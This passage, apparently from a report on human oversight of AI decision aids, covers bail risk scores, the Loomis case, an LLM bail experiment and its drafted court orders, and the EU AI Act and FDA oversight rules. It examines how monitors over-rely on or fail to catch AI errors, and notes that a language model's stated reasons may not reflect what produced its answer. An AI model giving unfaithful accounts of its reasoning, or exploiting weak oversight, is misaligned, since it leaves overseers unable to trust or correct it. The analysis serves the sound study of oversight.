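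Unlike a restaurant's customers, a defendant can challenge the decision and expects reasons for it. Some risk tools are commercial secrets, so a defendant can't check how the company calculated his score, and courts have done little to restrict these tools. With the PSA, the hypothetical defendant's lawyer can point out that a slow court added three points to his score. But the printout explains only the score, so if the judge rejects the recommendation because the man has just found a job, the judge has to give that reason.

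### Language models as advisers and drafters

A language model can give reasons in plain English, which the PSA can't. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an older open-weight model, on the Dane County cases. They gave it 12 facts about each defendant, all PSA inputs, and instructed it to act as a Dane County judge and weigh the risk of unnecessary jail against the risks of release. They told it to answer with a 0 for release or a 1 for cash bail, followed by a detailed explanation.

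The model was harsher than the judge and less accurate overall. It would have set unnecessary cash bail more often in every group the researchers examined. The model was at a disadvantage because it had no information about the incident or what the lawyers had said. A current model with the whole file might do much better. The researchers also never gave the tested model's answers to a judge, so the test can't show whether its explanations would have persuaded one.

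A language model's explanations would be harder to check than a table of points. If the PSA report lists an open charge, the judge knows that it added three points to the new-arrest total. If a language model writes that the open charge was decisive, that may not be what produced its answer. Software could check the explanation by removing the charge from the facts and seeing whether the answer changes, as engineers can do with a patient's blood pressure reading.

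Judges can also use language models for legal research and drafting, where they have more to check against than with a prediction. Suppose the judge sets $300 in cash bail for the invented defendant and asks a model to draft the order. The draft lists two missed hearings, cites the state's bail law and quotes two earlier decisions. The judge or a clerk can check the court record, which shows only one missed hearing. They can look up the two decisions to see whether they exist, contain the quoted words and support the point. A legal database may also show whether a higher court has since overruled them. These checks, like Ashoo's on medical answers, would be quicker if the draft linked each fact to a page of the court file and each quotation to its source.

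As with an AI agent's web search, omissions from the draft are much harder to check. If a third decision points towards release and the model doesn't mention it, the judge has no link to open. Courts have one advantage over hospitals here, because lawyers on each side have a reason to find whatever the other side would prefer to ignore. But they usually argue before the judge writes the order, so if the model's draft omits one of their arguments, they may not find out until she has signed it.

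A draft can also be factually correct and still misstate why the judge made her decision. She may have set bail because of the missed hearing, while the model writes a page about the open charge because that makes a smoother argument. The defendant would then spend his appeal attacking a reason that played no part in the decision. Checking the draft against a database would not reveal this error, since only the judge knows her reasons. She could catch it by writing her reasons down in a few lines before she opens the draft, then comparing the two. This form of cognitive forcing takes a judge less time than it takes a doctor, because she has to reach the decision herself anyway.

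## What courts and regulators require monitors to be shown

Designers must also meet legal requirements, whatever users want. Lawyers advised the Geneva hospital during its workshops, but a court or regulator usually decides what a monitor must see, and designers then have to work out how to show it.

### A warning attached to a secret score

One well-known requirement comes from the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included three bar charts from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which showed him at high risk on scales from one to ten. The judge cited the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five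 of supervision.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept the tool's formula secret. Loomis could check a list of 21 questions and answers, such as how often police had arrested him, but he could not see how much each answer counted toward his score.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and let judges go on using COMPAS, within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning that:

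- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population
- its developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

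The court expected the warning to help judges decide how much weight to give the score, but offered no evidence that it would. The case gave some reason for doubt. Loomis's report already stated that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison, and the judge still mentioned them when ruling out probation. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the scores, which may be true, but people often misjudge what influenced them.

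### What happened when researchers tested the warning

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated the risk of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail. The summary from Max Planck Law gives these results:

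| What participants received | Effect on bail decisions |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | None |
| The warnings in plainer language | Essentially none |
| Plain warnings and a statement that the predictions were not very accurate | Essentially none |
| The court's warnings, without first deciding on their own | None |
| Feedback and a reward for correct answers | Small and statistically weak |
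| Feedback, a reward and strong graphical warnings | They followed the advice less, particularly when it was closer to the truth |

The warnings did change participants' risk estimates and confidence. But someone who lowers an estimate from 70% to 65% may still refuse bail. Participants also got no better at predicting which defendants would reoffend.

A warning that is the same on every report can't show which scores are wrong. Suppose a score is right about 65 of 100 defendants, and a judge follows it for 80 of them without knowing which scores are right. The judge gets 52 right by following the score and 7 by rejecting it, 59 in all. If the warning makes the judge follow the score for only 60 defendants, it reduces over-reliance but makes decisions worse, because the total falls to 53.

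The participants were not judges, and they decided on bail, whereas the court wrote its warning for sentencing. Judges might take an official warning more seriously, though perhaps less so after seeing it many times. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test a notice before treating it as a safeguard.

A specific warning would probably help more. "This score includes a missed hearing, and nobody has recorded the reason" gives the judge something to ask about, like the fog warning in the vehicle experiments. The court's demand for independent reasons may also help more than its warning, because an appeal court can check whether the judge gave any. But a judge who has already seen a high score can easily find reasons to agree with it.

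### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further and regulates the system's design. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. For the chest-pain system, the provider would be the software company and the deployer would be the hospital.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret and properly use its output. The provider must also give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks, the data it needs and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

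This information goes to the hospital and may never reach the doctor. A manual could state on page 40 that the system misses more heart attacks in women, and a doctor seeing a female patient would not know. To be useful during a consultation, the warning has to appear on the screen when it applies to the patient.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, summarise its demands as access to the system's capabilities and limitations, and the ability to detect problems, avoid over-reliance, and stop or modify the system. Oversight must also match the risk and the context. The Act lists five abilities, which designers could support in the chest-pain system like this:

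| What the monitor must be able to do | Possible feature |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | A statement that it checks only for heart attacks, its error rate for similar patients, and an alert that nobody entered the time of onset |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | A field for the doctor's own decision, which she fills in before the advice appears |
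| Interpret its output correctly | "About 2 in 100 patients like this have a heart attack within a month" instead of "low risk" |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | "Admit" and "discharge" buttons that take equal effort |
| Interrupt it safely | A way to switch it off for the whole department and return to the ordinary chest-pain procedure |

The duty about automation bias is the easiest to satisfy formally, because it requires only that monitors can stay aware of the tendency. A company might try to meet it with a notice on the login page, which would probably help as little as the warnings in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment. Making a doctor answer before seeing the AI's advice does more to prevent over-reliance, though it can also make her defend a wrong answer. A hospital could instead plant test cases in her work and show her which errors she missed.

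Paperwork can also make an override button harder to use. If a hospital asks doctors for a written reason only when they reject the AI's advice, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Virginia's sentencing guidelines have the same effect on judges, who must explain in writing only when they depart from the guidelines.

Stopping a system matters most when it acts by itself. Saghafian and colleagues cite research in which people in automated vehicles often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they could take over. A stop button is little use to them if they have only ten seconds to understand what is going wrong. When an AI only advises a doctor, there is less to stop, but the doctor still needs time to reconsider before signing.

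Sterz and colleagues argue that their four conditions for effective oversight are more general and more useful in practice than the Act's provisions. The Act's five abilities mostly concern what the monitor knows and what she can change. They do little to help a doctor who is too tired to concentrate, or whose manager complains whenever she slows down. A separate article requires deployers to choose monitors with the necessary competence, training and authority, which a screen cannot provide.

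### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

Articles 13 and 14 apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and neither is in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates, one for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and a later one for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. National Law Review includes medical devices in the later group.

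| System | Date |
|---|---|
| AI that helps a judge research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that helps police or other law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment | 2 August 2028 |

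Courts will therefore have to comply before most hospitals. Most software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment needs an outside assessment under EU device law, so the chest-pain system would normally fall under the 2028 date. If it also decided which emergency patients a doctor sees first, it could fall under both dates. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The position of medical devices may change again, because the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the list of product laws that their classification depends on.

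Software that only schedules hearings or removes names from judgments is generally not high-risk. A general chatbot is harder to classify because this depends largely on the purpose the provider intended. A judge who uses one on her own initiative to research a point of law may get none of the features that a product built for courts would have to include.

### The American test of independent review

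American law uses transparency as a condition for escaping regulation. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document from January 2026. Software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from an ECG.
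2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

A system that reads chest X-rays, like the one in Jabbour's experiment, fails the first criterion, so no explanation can exempt it. Software that fails any of the criteria is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

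For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended users and patients, the data it needs, and how they developed and validated it. They should describe the underlying data and clinical studies so that a doctor can judge whether these fit her own patients. The software should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. In the chest-pain case, it would show that the time of onset is missing.

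The FDA expects this background in plain language even when the software is proprietary. This is stricter than Wisconsin's approach, under which judges were warned that the formula was secret but were not shown it. The FDA also recommends first showing the information that matters most to the decision, with more detail available, to avoid overloading the doctor.

FDA does not consider the fourth criterion met if the decision is urgent, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the recommendation. Officials gave examples at a town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can avoid enforcement, but software that does so for acute pain after an injury cannot. Software that predicts heart problems can also avoid enforcement, unless it predicts them for the next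 24 hours.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The agency reasons that automation bias increases under time pressure, a sensible principle for which it cites only one conference paper, from 2004.

The third criterion could lead designers to choose a worse display. The FDA accepts a list of options but objects to a single specific answer, unless only one is clinically appropriate. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, however, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list than as a single diagnosis. This was one experiment with a small number of wrong answers, and a treatment list may work differently, but it suggests testing a list before assuming that it protects the doctor's judgement.

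The fourth criterion also concerns whether a doctor can review the advice, not whether she does so or catches errors. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their software meets it. If developers only asked doctors whether they understood the display, even heatmaps might pass. A better test would include wrong recommendations and count how many the doctors rejected.

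Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, though the FDA mentions it as one method that developers might have to describe. It is therefore unclear whether a language model's account of its own reasoning could count as the basis of a recommendation. Such an account may not reflect what produced the answer, so links to the guideline and the patient's test results would be a safer basis for review.

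### Guidance for judges who use AI

Guidance on judges' own use of language models mostly covers what judges should check and places few demands on the software. In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance of October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research the judge can't verify independently. Judges generally don't have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment.

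In 2025, California adopted a rule that requires courts that allow generative AI to have a policy on its use. Under the policy, staff must take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material and correct errors, and judges must do the same in their administrative work. For judges' work on cases, the state only recommends similar precautions. The policy must require disclosure when a published work consists entirely of AI output, so an AI-generated order that a judge had edited slightly would not need a disclosure.

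These rules help more with false citations than with omissions, which a judge can miss even after taking every reasonable step to verify a draft. A duty to verify also does not require the vendor to link each statement to the court file.

### Protection for the public or blame for the monitor

The researcher Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight of AI can do harm. According to a summary of his critique by Sterz and colleagues, he analysed 41 policy documents and found that many called for human discretion over AI. But there is little evidence that people can reliably combine their own judgement with a system's to do better than either alone. A rule that assumes they can may legitimise a flawed system. Green therefore wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight.

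The rule can also shift blame to the person with the least control. Suppose a hospital buys the chest-pain system and gives each doctor less time with each patient because the AI saves time. The AI makes a mistake, the doctor approves it, and the patient dies. The hospital's records show that the doctor saw a warning about automation bias, had an override button and clicked "approve". All three features comply with the rules, but they also help the hospital argue that the death was the doctor's fault. Saghafian and colleagues describe the same problem in automated systems generally, where operators remain responsible even though they are less involved and understand less of what the system is doing.

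Without a duty of oversight, though, the patient would depend entirely on the AI. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases of operators catching automated systems' errors, and research on what helps them do so. A better duty would specify how well the monitoring must work. A regulator could require a hospital to show, by planting test cases, that its doctors catch enough of the AI's errors without overriding too much of its good advice.

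The rule would need to cover both how often doctors catch the AI's errors and how often they reject its correct advice. Suppose the AI is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and doctors wrongly reject 2% of its correct advice, which creates 190 new errors. If they catch 60% of the AI's errors, they prevent 300, a net gain of 110 correct decisions. If they catch 40%, they prevent 200, and the net gain is only 10. The hospital would also need many planted errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If doctors caught 30 of 50, their true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

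If the doctors failed the test, the hospital would have to change the screen, give them more time, restrict the AI to easier cases or stop using it. The people who chose and designed the arrangement would then bear the burden. Green also demands evidence in advance, so his critique applies most strongly to duties that nobody tests.

Some designs make performance easier to specify. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system proceeds alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people and systems together were more accurate when people could choose only from the set. But when the right answer lies outside the set, a person limited to it can't correct the mistake. A high-risk system in the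 EU would have to let the monitor choose something else, which might lose some of the gain in accuracy.

Courts could test some kinds of monitoring by planting errors in a draft order, such as an invented precedent or an extra missed hearing, and checking whether the judge or clerk notices. A wrong bail decision is harder to plant because there is often no agreed right answer to compare it with.
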